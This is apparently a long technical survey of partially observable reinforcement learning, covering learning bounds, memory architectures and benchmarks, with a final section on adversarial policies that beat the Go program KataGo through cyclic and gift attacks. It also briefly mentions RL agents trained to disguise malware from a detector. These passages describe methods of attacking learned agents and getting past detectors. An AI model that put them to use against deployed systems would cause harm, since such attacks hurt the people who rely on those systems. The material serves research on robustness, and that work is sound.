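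For problems with more states than observations, a version of the condition requires that the next m observations together reveal the state. The number of episodes needed then depends on A^m, and Liu and colleagues show that at least A^(m−1) can be necessary. The lock without a light meets this condition only if m covers the whole episode, which gives 10^10 again.

The algorithm uses few episodes but a lot of computation. In each round, it has to solve a planning problem and choose the most promising model at the same time, which is even harder than planning alone. A direct implementation takes time exponential in the size of the model.

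### Observations that make planning feasible

The lock is hard to learn because it gives no useful observations before the end. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, noticed something similar in one of the constructions that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had used to show that planning is hard, where the agent gets no observations at all. They therefore asked whether planning becomes easier when the observations carry some information. Their condition, γ-observability, is

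‖Zb − Zb'‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b'‖₁

for all beliefs b and b', where γ is now a measure of how informative the observations are, not the discount factor. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 1/2. The condition closely resembles weak revealing, and Liu and colleagues show that γ and α differ by at most factors of the order of √S and √O. Neither restricts how the state changes. Golowich and colleagues consider this an advantage, since an engineer can often improve the sensors but not the dynamics of the system.

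Observability makes beliefs forget where they started. Suppose one observer begins with the correct belief and another considers all S states equally likely, and both then update on the same actions and observations. After t steps, the expected distance between their beliefs is at most about (1 − γ⁴)^t S. A planner can therefore ignore old events and base the policy on a window of recent actions and observations. The running time is

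H (OA)^(C log(SH/ε)/γ⁴)

for a policy within ε of the best, where C is a constant. This is quasi-polynomial, which means that it grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. For n = 1,000, n^(log₂ n) is about 10^30 and 2^n is about 10^301. Golowich and colleagues also show that no algorithm can do much better under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain logic problems are.

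The guarantee is too weak to use directly. With γ = 1/2 and 100 states, the bound takes 143 steps to fall below 0.01. With 100 observations and two actions, there are 200^143, or about 10^329, possible windows of that length. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) point out in *To Distill or Decide?* that the full theorem also contains a large constant that slows the guaranteed rate further. They prove a much better bound for accurate sensors. If each observation identifies the state with probability 0.99 and is arbitrary otherwise, the bound for 100 states falls to about 0.01 in six steps.

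Dobson and colleagues weaken the condition by calling a POMDP ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from a single observation is right with probability at least ρ in every state. The corridor with three look-alike squares is not observable, because the agent receives the same observation in all three, but it is 1/3-decodable, because the agent can guess among them at random. For any fixed ρ, planning again takes quasi-polynomial time. A linear programme finds the best ρ in polynomial time, whereas computing the best γ is NP-hard.

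The proof doesn't assume that the influence of the agent's initial belief fades over time. With ρ = 1/3, the chance of 12 wrong guesses in a row is below 1%, so the agent has almost certainly guessed the state correctly at some recent step. If it knew which step, it could calculate its belief from there and ignore everything earlier. It doesn't know, but it can track the probability that its last correct guess was one step ago, two steps ago and so on, which takes far less memory than the full history.

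Decodability helps with planning but not with learning. The combination lock without a light has two states at each step, so a random guess of the state is right half the time. The lock is therefore 1/2-decodable, yet learning the combination still takes billions of episodes.

### When each observation determines the state

Camera images often contain enough information to identify the state, but the agent has to learn how to interpret them. Theorists model this as a block MDP, in which many observations can come from the same state, but each observation can come from only one. The agent doesn't know the decoder, which is the function that maps each observation to its state. The photographs of a tic-tac-toe board fit this model if every photograph is clear enough to identify the state. The state is then not hidden, but an agent that is still learning the decoder can misidentify it.

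The number of episodes needed to learn a good policy is polynomial in the size of the underlying MDP and in log |Φ|, where Φ is the set of decoders the learner considers. It doesn't depend on the number of possible images. If the decoder is a network with a million parameters of 32 bits each, |Φ| is 2^32,000,000, but its natural logarithm is only about 22 million. However, without further assumptions, the known algorithms take time polynomial in |Φ| itself, which is impractical for a set this large.

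This difficulty might come from training neural networks, which is also hard in theory but often works well in practice. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, therefore compared learning to act with supervised prediction on the same kind of observations. In the prediction task, the learner receives observations with labels whose average depends only on the hidden state, and must predict that average for new observations. In the exploration task, it must find policies that together reach every reachable state, without any rewards. They construct block MDPs in which exploration takes more computing time than prediction by a factor larger than any fixed polynomial.

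The proof relies on a cryptographic assumption about a problem called learning parities with noise. The solver must find a secret subset of positions in a string of bits. It sees random strings, each labeled by whether the number of ones in the secret positions is odd or even, but some of the labels are wrong. The problem is assumed to become very hard as the share of wrong labels approaches one half. In the constructed block MDPs, prediction is no harder than solving the problem with few wrong labels, while exploration is at least as hard as solving it with many.

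This first result concerns exploration without rewards, and a second covers agents that receive them. Under another standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn a good policy in every block MDP, even if it can use a perfect solver for the prediction task. The agent never sees the states, so apart from the rewards it has no obvious labels to predict. The data it collects also depend on its own policy, which it may have to improve before it can reach informative states. In some special cases, such as episodes of a single step, solving the prediction task is enough. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) studies which solvers an efficient learner needs and gives cryptographic evidence that low-rank MDPs, a more general class, are harder than block MDPs.

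### Do real tasks resemble the hard cases?

A worst-case result shows that some POMDPs are hard, but it doesn't establish that typical ones are. Liu and colleagues note that learning systems have succeeded at poker and StarCraft, which both involve hidden information. Steier's 2026 survey reports that theorists have focused on structured classes of POMDPs because the general problem remains intractable. But few studies check whether real tasks belong to these classes.

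Driving does not satisfy all of these conditions. A child behind a parked van may not change the car's observations, in which case α and γ are both 0. The version of weak revealing that uses several observations may still apply, because the car can see behind the van as it moves forward. However, the resources needed for learning grow exponentially with the number of steps before the child comes into view.

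Song and colleagues tested a stronger condition, that a few recent observations determine the state exactly. They used three simulated tasks in which an agent controls the movement of a walker, a dog or a humanoid using camera images. Networks trained to predict the state from recent images kept making errors, especially early in an episode. This suggests that the condition is too strict for these tasks, although the networks may also have missed information in the images.

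### Training with access to the state

In many applications, the state is hidden only when the agent is in use. A simulator stores the exact position of every object, and a training algorithm can use this privileged information even though the finished policy must work without it. The method is common in robotics. *PTLD* (2026), a study of robot hands with touch sensors, trains one network on privileged observations in simulation and a second that receives only what the real robot's sensors can supply. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) uses privileged information to train a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will develop.

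Privileged information makes the combination lock easy. During training, the learner sees whether the lock is in the good state, so it finds the combination in at most 91 episodes and can then enter it without seeing the state. More generally, if the last L observations and actions determine the state, learning without privileged information can take on the order of A^L episodes. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a polynomial number of episodes and polynomial computation are enough when privileged information is available. The result also covers other cases in which the previous state, the last action and the new observation always determine the new state.

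Privileged training mainly helps with learning. Song and colleagues note that finding a good policy with it is still as hard as planning in the worst case. A planner that already has the model can simulate any number of episodes with the states visible, so privileged training gives it nothing new.

The most common method, expert distillation, first trains an expert that sees the state and then trains a student to imitate it from observations alone. This fails in the tiger problem, because an expert that sees the tiger opens the correct door at once and never listens. The student therefore opens a door at random and does much worse than an agent that listens first. Cai and colleagues prove that such losses can occur even in observable POMDPs with unlimited training data. In their example, which has two states and a single step, the student loses about an eighth of the maximum reward when γ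 = 1/2.

Another method, the asymmetric actor-critic, does not use imitation. The network that chooses actions receives only the history, while a second network, which also receives the state, estimates how good those actions are. The first network can then learn that listening is useful. Cai and colleagues show that the standard version may need more than a polynomial number of episodes in observable POMDPs. Their modified version, which also learns beliefs, needs a polynomial number of episodes and quasi-polynomial time.

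Whether distillation works also depends on how predictable the environment is. Song and colleagues analyse a sensor that identifies the state except with probability δ. If the state changes deterministically, each observation also helps to identify later states, and the student performs nearly as well as the expert. If the state changes at random, old observations may not help to correct a new error. In the worst case, the student's behaviour then differs from the expert's by an amount of the order of δH, where H is the number of steps in an episode, however many past observations the student uses. With δ = 0.01 and H = 100, that is about one misread state per episode.

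Song and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments. Without random disturbances, distillation performed best on all three locomotion tasks and trained faster than reinforcement learning without privileged information, provided that the expert also labelled situations the student had reached. When they added random noise to the motors of the humanoid and the dog, reinforcement learning overtook distillation at the higher noise levels. More past images sometimes improved reinforcement learning but did not improve distillation.

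The best expert to imitate was sometimes one trained with more motor noise than the student's environment had. At a noise of 0.2, students of some of these experts did better than students of the expert trained at that level, and considerably better for the humanoid. Song and colleagues attribute this to the experts' smoother behaviour. A student that cannot tell similar states apart can more easily imitate an expert that acts similarly in them.

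## What memory can recover

Since exact beliefs are rarely practical, deep agents learn a substitute. A memory function f combines the latest observation and the last action with the previous memory:

mₜ = f(oₜ, aₜ₋₁, mₜ₋₁)

The policy then uses mₜ in place of the state. Bayes' rule determines what a belief must contain, but training only adjusts f to increase the agent's reward, so mₜ may not hold everything relevant in the history.

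### Four kinds of memory

The simplest memory is a stack of the last m observations, which the network receives as one large input. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that agents for Atari video games often use this method, called frame stacking. One frame shows where a ball is, and two or more also show which way it is moving. The stack keeps recent observations exactly and drops everything older than m steps.

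A recurrent network instead carries a vector of fixed size from step to step. It can hold information indefinitely, but it has to compress the whole history into that vector, and training determines what gets lost. The most common type, long short-term memory (LSTM), has gates, which are learned multipliers that control how much old content to keep, how much new input to write and how much to pass on. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler version. In 2015, Hausknecht and Stone built an early example, the deep recurrent Q-network, by putting an LSTM into an Atari-playing network and showing it single frames. *When Sensors Fail* (Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it matched the original network on fully observable games and lost less performance when the observations became partial.

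A transformer keeps past observations separate and computes at each step how much weight to give each one, so it can use a single old observation without having compressed it first. It loses observations that fall outside its context window, and longer windows take more computation. Gated Transformer-XL (GTrXL), a version adapted to reinforcement learning, also stores internal results from earlier steps to reach further back.

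A world model often has a recurrent memory too, but it is trained to predict the next observation, so the memory has to retain whatever helps with that prediction, even when rewards are rare. It may still drop a small detail that hardly affects the predictions but later determines the reward. The agent can also use the model to plan, which Echchahed and Castro describe as requiring less experience but making the system more complex.

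### The T-maze

The T-maze tests whether an agent can remember one thing for a long time. In the version that AIhub's *Memory traces in reinforcement learning* (2025) describes, the agent enters a corridor from the left and sees a red or green tile. At the far end, it should go up if the tile was red and down if it was green. The junction looks the same in both cases, so an agent without memory can only guess and is right half the time.

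If the corridor is k tiles long, a stack needs at least k observations to still contain the cue when the agent reaches the junction. With four possible observations and k = 20, there are 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, possible stacks. A learner that treats each stack separately has too many cases to learn, as does one that keeps a table of Go positions.

Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, replace the stack with a moving average:

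zₜ = λzₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)yₜ

Here yₜ is a list with a 1 for the colour the agent sees and a 0 for every other colour, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the past fades. With four colours, the memory trace z consists of four numbers, however long the corridor is. When the agent reaches the junction, the cue still has the weight

(1 − λ)λ^(k−1)

For k = 20, the weight is about one in a million if λ = 0.5, and 0.019 if λ = 0.95. It is greatest when λ = (k − 1)/k, the value that Eberhard and colleagues use in their proof.

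If λ is a fraction such as 1/2 or 19/20, two different finite histories always produce different traces, so in principle the trace loses no information. But the traces can be hard to tell apart. With λ = 0.5, the traces for a red and a green start differ by about a millionth at the junction, so the learner needs a function whose output changes sharply between nearly identical inputs. With λ = (k − 1)/k, the required steepness grows only in proportion to k.

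Eberhard and colleagues compare how hard it is to learn with stacks and with traces in the T-maze. They measure the size of the function class the learner must choose from to predict the return without error, defined as the logarithm of the number of noticeably different functions in the class. With |Y| possible observations and a corridor of k tiles, this measure grows at least as fast as |Y|^k for stacks and at most as fast as k^(|Y|−1) for traces. With four observations, these bounds are 4^k and k³. Doubling the corridor from 20 to 40 tiles multiplies the first bound by about a trillion and the second by eight.

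The theorem covers predicting a fixed policy's return from recorded runs, and the amount of data that guarantees a good prediction grows with this measure. It doesn't cover finding a good policy, and the learning lower bounds still hold for the combination lock, where the observations contain no cue to remember. The designer also has to choose a λ that suits the corridor.

In their experiments on learning to act, with 50 training runs per setting, agents with traces coped with much longer corridors than agents with stacked frames. The stacks were as long as the corridor, so the input always included the cue, but the networks became so large that they were hard to train. In another test, an agent moved at random along a line of 1,001 positions and received one of 11 observations, which was random half the time. Predicting the return from a trace took 11 adjustable weights, while a table over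 stacks of five observations would take 161,051. The traces gave clearly lower errors.

### Checking that memory made the difference

A higher score on a partly observable task doesn't prove that an agent has a better memory. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained agents to control simulated walking robots while hiding either the positions or the velocities of the joints. More often than not, a recurrent agent with these partial observations beat a memoryless agent that saw the full state. Something other than missing information limited the memoryless agent, so a new memory method could raise the score on these tasks without recovering anything hidden.

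Tao and colleagues therefore want a benchmark to cover many forms of partial observability, such as blocked views, the need to track objects and uncertainty about the agent's own location, because many evaluations only add noise or delete a few measurements. The tasks should also be memory-improvable, which means that agents with more state information score clearly higher than otherwise similar agents with less.

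They illustrate the second requirement with the game Battleship. One agent learns only whether its last shot hit. Another sees a grid of all its earlier hits and misses, and a third also sees the ships. With a good memory, the first agent should play as well as the second. It usually can't match the third, because the record of past shots doesn't reveal where all the ships are.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, build this kind of comparison into a set of ten small video games. Every game has a fully observable and a partly observable version with the same rules, image size and controls. This lets them calculate two quantities for each type of memory:

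- The observability gap is the score of an agent with memory on the full version minus its score on the partial version.
- The memory bias is the score of an agent with memory on the full version minus the score of an agent without memory on the same version.

An agent's score on the partial version therefore equals the memoryless agent's score on the full version, plus the bias, minus the gap. Two of the seven architectures tested, Gated Delta Nets and MinGRU, scored almost the same on the partial versions, at 0.469 and 0.471 out of 1. The gap was 0.090 smaller for Gated Delta Nets, but their bias was 0.091 worse. Gated Delta Nets recovered more of the hidden state but lost that advantage because they were harder to train or had some other handicap.

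The bias was negative for all seven architectures, so memory lowered scores when agents didn't need it. With Tao and colleagues' walking robots, recurrent agents instead had an unexplained advantage. Comparing scores alone can therefore make a memory method look better or worse than it is.

### Overwriting old cues and bridging missing ones

In the T-maze, the agent only has to remember a cue, but other tasks also require it to replace old information, as a driver following diversion signs discards the last instruction when a new one appears. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, test this ability with an Endless T-Maze, a chain of corridors that each begin with a new cue. They compared an LSTM and GTrXL with two structured memories. Fast and Forgetful Memory stores a set of fading traces, and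 Stable Hadamard Memory learns which parts of a stored matrix to strengthen or weaken. They trained each agent ten times and tested every run on 100 episodes. The table gives average success rates for some of the settings.

| Corridors | LSTM | Fast and Forgetful | Stable Hadamard | GTrXL | No memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, random length up to 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
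| 10, all of length 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| 10, all of length 10 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 3, random length up to 5 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 10, random length up to 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Fast and Forgetful Memory handled ten cues at regular intervals but failed when the intervals varied, while the LSTM handled both. Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect that the LSTM succeeded because its learned forget gate can clear the memory when a new cue arrives, instead of letting old content fade on a schedule. In a follow-up, a recurrent network without gates did worse than a GRU, and the GRU adapted less well than the LSTM to new corridor lengths.

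The LSTM's advantage did not extend to their second task. In Color-Cubes, the agent has to find a cube of a given colour on a grid after the colours have disappeared from view, while other cubes jump to new places. With three cubes, every agent scored zero. With a single cube, the LSTM agent succeeded 52% of the time, and the agents with the other three memories always succeeded. The comparison has no agent that sees the colours throughout, so the zeros could come from a failure of memory or from some other difficulty in the task. Tao and colleagues want benchmarks to remove this ambiguity.

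Vogt-Lowell and colleagues found a different ranking when sensors failed. They trained agents to control four simulated robots and divided the sensors into three groups, so that all the sensors in a group could fail together. At the failure and recovery rates they give, a sensor works about 61% of the time. The agent received a zero for each missing reading and a marker that it was missing. Across eight training runs per agent, a plain transformer had the highest median score on all four robots. The GRU and two other recurrent models often did no better than an agent without memory. When all sensors worked, the memoryless agent was frequently the best.

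The two studies are compatible. At a recovery rate of 90% per step, a group outage lasts only 1.1 steps on average, so the last good reading is usually very recent and a transformer can find it in its window. In the Endless T-Maze, the agent has to remember a cue for the length of a corridor and then forget it. The only transformer in that study was GTrXL, which also did poorly with failing sensors. An older result also favours recurrence. According to *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* (2023), a GRU agent performed best on the 46 tasks of the original POPGym benchmark. No architecture is best in general, so a designer has to know how old the relevant information will be and whether it will go out of date.

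Vogt-Lowell and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the expected loss from sensor failures. The bound grows in proportion to the time each sensor is down and to how sharply the policy reacts to changes in its input. The proof assumes that failures occur independently of the state, so it doesn't cover a sensor that tends to fail when the agent needs it most.

### What happens when designers ignore the problem

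Many applied projects use no memory for tasks that call for it. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity, where a defender rarely sees which machines an intruder already controls. Two reviewers judged each paper independently. They found a clear failure to deal with partial observability in 20 papers and a lesser one in another 20. Eight of these 40 papers acknowledged the problem but did not address it. The other 26 either handled it or had a task where it didn't arise.

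These figures count design flaws but don't show how much each flaw reduced performance. McFadden and colleagues measured that effect in Link, a program that learns to construct inputs that expose a common weakness in websites. Its designers had used a single feature for several different HTML tags, so different attack strings looked identical to the agent. The designers introduced this aliasing themselves, as with the coarse distance bins in the driving example. Representing the tags separately increased the number of features from 47 to 53 and raised the share of weaknesses found from 75.2% to 85.3%, averaged over 20 runs. The 95% confidence intervals, 59.4 to 90.9 and 76.7 to 94.0, overlap considerably, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger.

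More information didn't always help. In another experiment, agents learned to disguise malware to evade a detector. Those that could see the detector's internal state did not reliably beat those that couldn't. Choosing actions at random already worked quite well in this task.

### When a bad observation stays in memory

Wang and colleagues also examined which past observations their trained agents used. In the fully observable games, the current image contains everything relevant, so earlier images should not influence the agent's estimate of future reward. The researchers measured how strongly the estimate at the end of an episode responded to small changes in each earlier image. In every game and for every architecture, images from the first two-thirds of the episode had a substantial effect, even though the networks had a direct connection that let them bypass the memory. Wang and colleagues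 call this value smearing.

Wang and colleagues tested whether spreading influence over many images makes agents more robust by reducing how much each image matters. They added noise to a single past image in recorded episodes. With a recurrent policy, this could change the estimated values and the preferred action long afterwards. Shuffling the first few images without altering them also changed the agents' choices, including those of a transformer in a pole-balancing game. Only the order was new, so the part of the network that processes single images could not have caused the change. Because the tests used recordings, they show altered decisions but not how many points an agent would lose in play. The study did not include world models, and whether accidental or deliberate disturbances last as long in them remains open.

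An exact belief handles an occasional false observation much better than a learned memory does, if the model includes the chance of error. In the tiger problem, one growl from the correct side cancels one from the wrong side. A learned memory has no such rule for an observation unlike anything in training.

How long a bad observation can do harm depends on the type of memory. A stack of four frames drops it after four steps. In a memory trace with λ = 0.95, its weight halves about every 14 steps, and an LSTM can hold it until the gates clear it. A shorter memory limits the damage but also discards genuine cues sooner. If glare makes the green tile at the start of the T-maze look red, an agent that remembers the cue perfectly takes the wrong turn every time, while an agent without memory still guesses correctly half the time.

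## Go programs that see the whole board and still lose

Go lets researchers study how a program fails when nothing is hidden and nobody has altered its input. The program receives the position of every stone, the surrounding software applies the rules exactly, and the opponent can only place stones or pass. In 2022, researchers still found a strategy that beat the strongest public Go program almost every time, even though a novice can defeat the same strategy.

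### How KataGo chooses a move

That program was KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019. Like AlphaGo Zero, it learns by playing against itself and combines a tree search with a neural network. The network's policy head gives each move a probability, and its value head estimates who will win.

The search builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. On each visit, it follows moves down the tree until it reaches a new position, runs the network on that position, and uses the result to update the average value of the moves that led there. In the standard version, the search picks the move a with the highest

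Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value found for the move so far, P(a) is its probability from the policy head, N(a) is the number of visits to the move, N is the number of visits to all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The second term directs the search towards moves that have a high probability or few visits. With c = 1, the second term for an untried move with a probability of 0.1% is 0.064 when N is 4,096 and about 3.2 when N is ten million. A longer search therefore examines moves to which the policy head gave very low probability, but it still uses the value head to evaluate the positions where it stops.

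### Training an opponent against one program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversarial policy against the Go program KataGo. An adversarial policy is an opponent that learns to make one particular agent fail through ordinary actions in a shared environment. Earlier researchers had trained such policies in simulated robot games. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but they did not use its internal weights. KataGo, which they call the victim, was frozen, so it could not learn from its losses.

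The adversary started with a random network and learned from its own moves in games against KataGo. When its search reached KataGo's turn, it took the move from KataGo's network instead of its own. This let it plan against KataGo's likely replies, although it did not account for KataGo's search. Since a random network would almost always lose to a superhuman program, training began against an early version of KataGo. Whenever the adversary won often enough, it moved on to a later version or one with more search.

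The first adversary exploited the end of the game. Play stops when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo used, a player gets no points for territory that still contains opposing stones. The adversary left stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without removing them. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network without search, and training it took only 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

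A repeat of the attack, this time against the patched program, used just under 14% of KataGo's training compute. The new adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched network playing without search. Against the original program with 4,096 visits per move, which is well above human strength, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million visits per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games (95% confidence interval about 58% to 84%). A search of that size takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

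The adversary plays Go badly. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, reports that Tony Wang, a novice player and one of the researchers, beat it by 65.5 and 36.5 points, although it notes that the adversary was at a disadvantage because its search was still predicting KataGo's moves. Other novices later beat it on a public Go server. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. A better Go program would beat the amateurs too, so these results show that the adversary exploits a specific weakness in KataGo.

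### Capturing the ring

In the successful strategy, called the cyclic attack, the adversary builds a group of stones that KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, for instance by capturing stones inside it or connecting it to other stones, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late, and the ring is so large that losing it decides the game.

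*Positional adversarial training*, from the same website, describes a game in which a version of KataGo from December 2023 used 65,536 visits per move. By move 98, KataGo had loosely surrounded the inner group with a ring of stones. It could still have saved this ring at move 210, but lost it at move 217.

In the original experiments, the value head typically gave KataGo a better than 99% chance of winning for most of the game. Often the estimate collapsed only one move before the capture. The search can correct the estimate only if it looks far enough ahead along the right moves. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, played the attack by hand and made this correction harder by giving the stones around the ring many liberties. KataGo then had to detect the danger earlier to have time to respond.

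The attack also works on other programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though its search was predicting a different program's moves. After studying the adversary's games, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games without computer help against the strongest bot then available on the KGS Go server, which was based on KataGo. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. According to Wang and colleagues, other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

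Pelrine even beat the KGS bot after giving it nine handicap stones, an enormous head start. In ordinary play, the human needs the head start. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports that Shin, the world's strongest professional, received two stones and extra time in a match meant to give both sides a roughly equal chance.

### Would more training on rings help?

One explanation is that rings are rare in self-play, so the network has had little opportunity to learn to judge them. If that is the whole problem, training on such positions should fix it.

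In an undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes a case where this worked, with no adversary involved. Problem 120 in *Igo Hatsuyōron*, an eighteenth-century collection, contains more than a dozen connected stones with a single liberty left, but capturing them at the wrong moment loses the fight. Programs trained on normal games misjudge the position badly. Wu trained KataGo for a week on games that all started from this position, and it found promising moves that he had not seen in earlier analyses.

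Wu tried a similar remedy for rings. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-made ring positions, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. *Early adversarial training* reports that by May 2023, KataGo beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games even without search. But after further training against the improved networks, the adversary started winning again with a slightly different ring.

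Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) went on to test later versions of KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The table shows how KataGo's official networks did against the adversaries trained to beat them.

| KataGo network | Attack | Visits per move | Games the adversary won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022, before the defence | cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| May 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
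| May 2023 | cyclic | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |

The adversaries differ from row to row, so the rise from 27% to 56% doesn't show that KataGo became easier to beat. But KataGo still had the weakness in May 2024, after almost a year and a half of training on rings.

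In the gift attack, which involves no ring, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back. The positional superko rule forbids the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position. Meanwhile, by capturing the two stones, the adversary has revived a group of its own that should have been dead. KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its input marks the moves they currently forbid, yet it failed to foresee the three-move sequence of gift, capture and illegal recapture.

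Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 network was superhuman from 64 visits per move, so too little search does not fully explain the attack's success at 512 visits. The attack works less well when KataGo searches much more, and Pelrine managed to reproduce it by hand only against KataGo with a single visit. In February 2024, Wu also added positions from this attack to KataGo's training.

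Tseng and colleagues also tested a more thorough defence. In each of nine rounds, they trained a copy of KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved copy. About 18% of the copy's training games were against the adversary, and the rest were ordinary self-play. By the end, the copy reliably beat the adversaries from earlier rounds with enough search. But the ninth adversary, trained against this final version, won 42% of games even when the copy used 65,536 visits.

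A separate adversary, which had not seen the intermediate versions, found another kind of ring attack. The adversary used less than 5% of the defended program's training compute and won 81% of games when that program searched with 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The defence therefore made this attack much less effective against deep search.

These results suggest that some practice with rings does not teach the network a general rule. It learns to handle the variants in its training but still fails on others that look much the same to a person. In the interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But the correct judgment can depend on details such as the number of liberties, the size of the enclosed spaces and any ko fights. If ten such details could each take three values, there would be 59,049 combinations.

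Poor coverage may still be the cause, because the number of examples needed depends on how far the network generalises from each one. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defence. Specialised training can also reduce performance elsewhere. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a network trained for months only on 9×9 boards will have forgotten how to judge other sizes.

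### Would a different network help?

Another possible cause is the convolutional architecture, which processes the board in small patches and needs many layers to carry information across it. Tseng and colleagues report that Wu suggested such a network learns a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on larger groups. Wu had already given KataGo a way to combine information from the whole board within a single layer, which made the program stronger but did not prevent the attack.

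A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so it should not have the weakness if convolution is the cause. Tseng and colleagues trained one with 16 layers only on games against itself, so it could not pick up the weakness by imitating a convolutional program. They estimate that, with 32,768 visits per move, it plays at the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

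The original adversary had never played this transformer, but won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand, and the transformer misjudged rings even on an 11×11 board. The weakness is therefore not limited to convolutional programs.

The transformer was a less demanding opponent than KataGo, though. Training it took 563 days of computing on a V100 graphics processor, while training the original adversary alone took about 2,223. The experiment shows that the transformer is vulnerable, but not that attacking it takes little computing compared with training it. Tseng and colleagues also leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

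Combining convolutional and transformer layers may help somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* identifies rings as one of the patterns that the usual architecture handles poorly, and presents ResTNet, which uses both kinds of layer. Tseng and colleagues report that ResTNet was more robust on a set of ring positions than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable.

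Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against itself may never learn that it judges rings wrongly, because its opponent makes the same mistake and doesn't exploit it. This would also explain why coverage is poor. To test the idea, researchers would have to train a strong Go program differently, for example against a varied population of opponents, and then attack it. If it were vulnerable too, the problem might lie in deep learning more generally.

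### Is this a failure of perception?

KataGo's mistake meets the broad definition of misreading a state, because the input supports a better conclusion than the network reaches. Anyone can count a ring's liberties on the board. There is also some evidence that the network represents these positions wrongly. Wang and colleagues compared its internal activity on a ring position and on the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. The activity was similar at layer 25 but differed strongly in a few channels at layer 26. Training on rings mostly changed those same channels. This is only a correlation, but it resembles what one might find in an image classifier that mishandles a certain shape.

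On the other hand, KataGo is given an exact description of the board, and its error is about what will happen next. Few people would say that a chess player who overlooks a forced checkmate has failed to see the pieces. By the first thought experiment for telling the obstacles apart, KataGo's problem is that Go has too many states for its training, because it still fails when given the correct state.

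Both descriptions are accurate, because the same network interprets the board and estimates who is winning, with no clear boundary between the two. Treating the failure as an error of judgement is more useful for choosing a remedy, since neither a better sensor nor a filter for altered input would help. Better training might help, and more search does help, up to a point.

### How far the evidence reaches

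One important advantage for the attackers was that KataGo's network stayed fixed while they trained against it. A person who lost to a ring of stones would watch for rings in the next game, but KataGo changes only when someone trains a new network. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a program while the attacker is still learning, but their experiments do not test this.

Second, the adversary could query the victim's network throughout its own training. A company could prevent this by keeping its network private and limiting the number of games. That would make an attack harder to develop, but someone could still learn one on a public program and use it elsewhere, as Pelrine did with the KGS bot.

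The experiments also cover only programs trained by self-play in the style of AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. They don't cover, for example, poker programs, which often use methods designed to limit how much any opponent can exploit them. One attack's failure is also weak evidence that the next will fail. The original adversary lost all 50 games against the May 2023 version of KataGo with 32 visits per move, but after more training it won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits.

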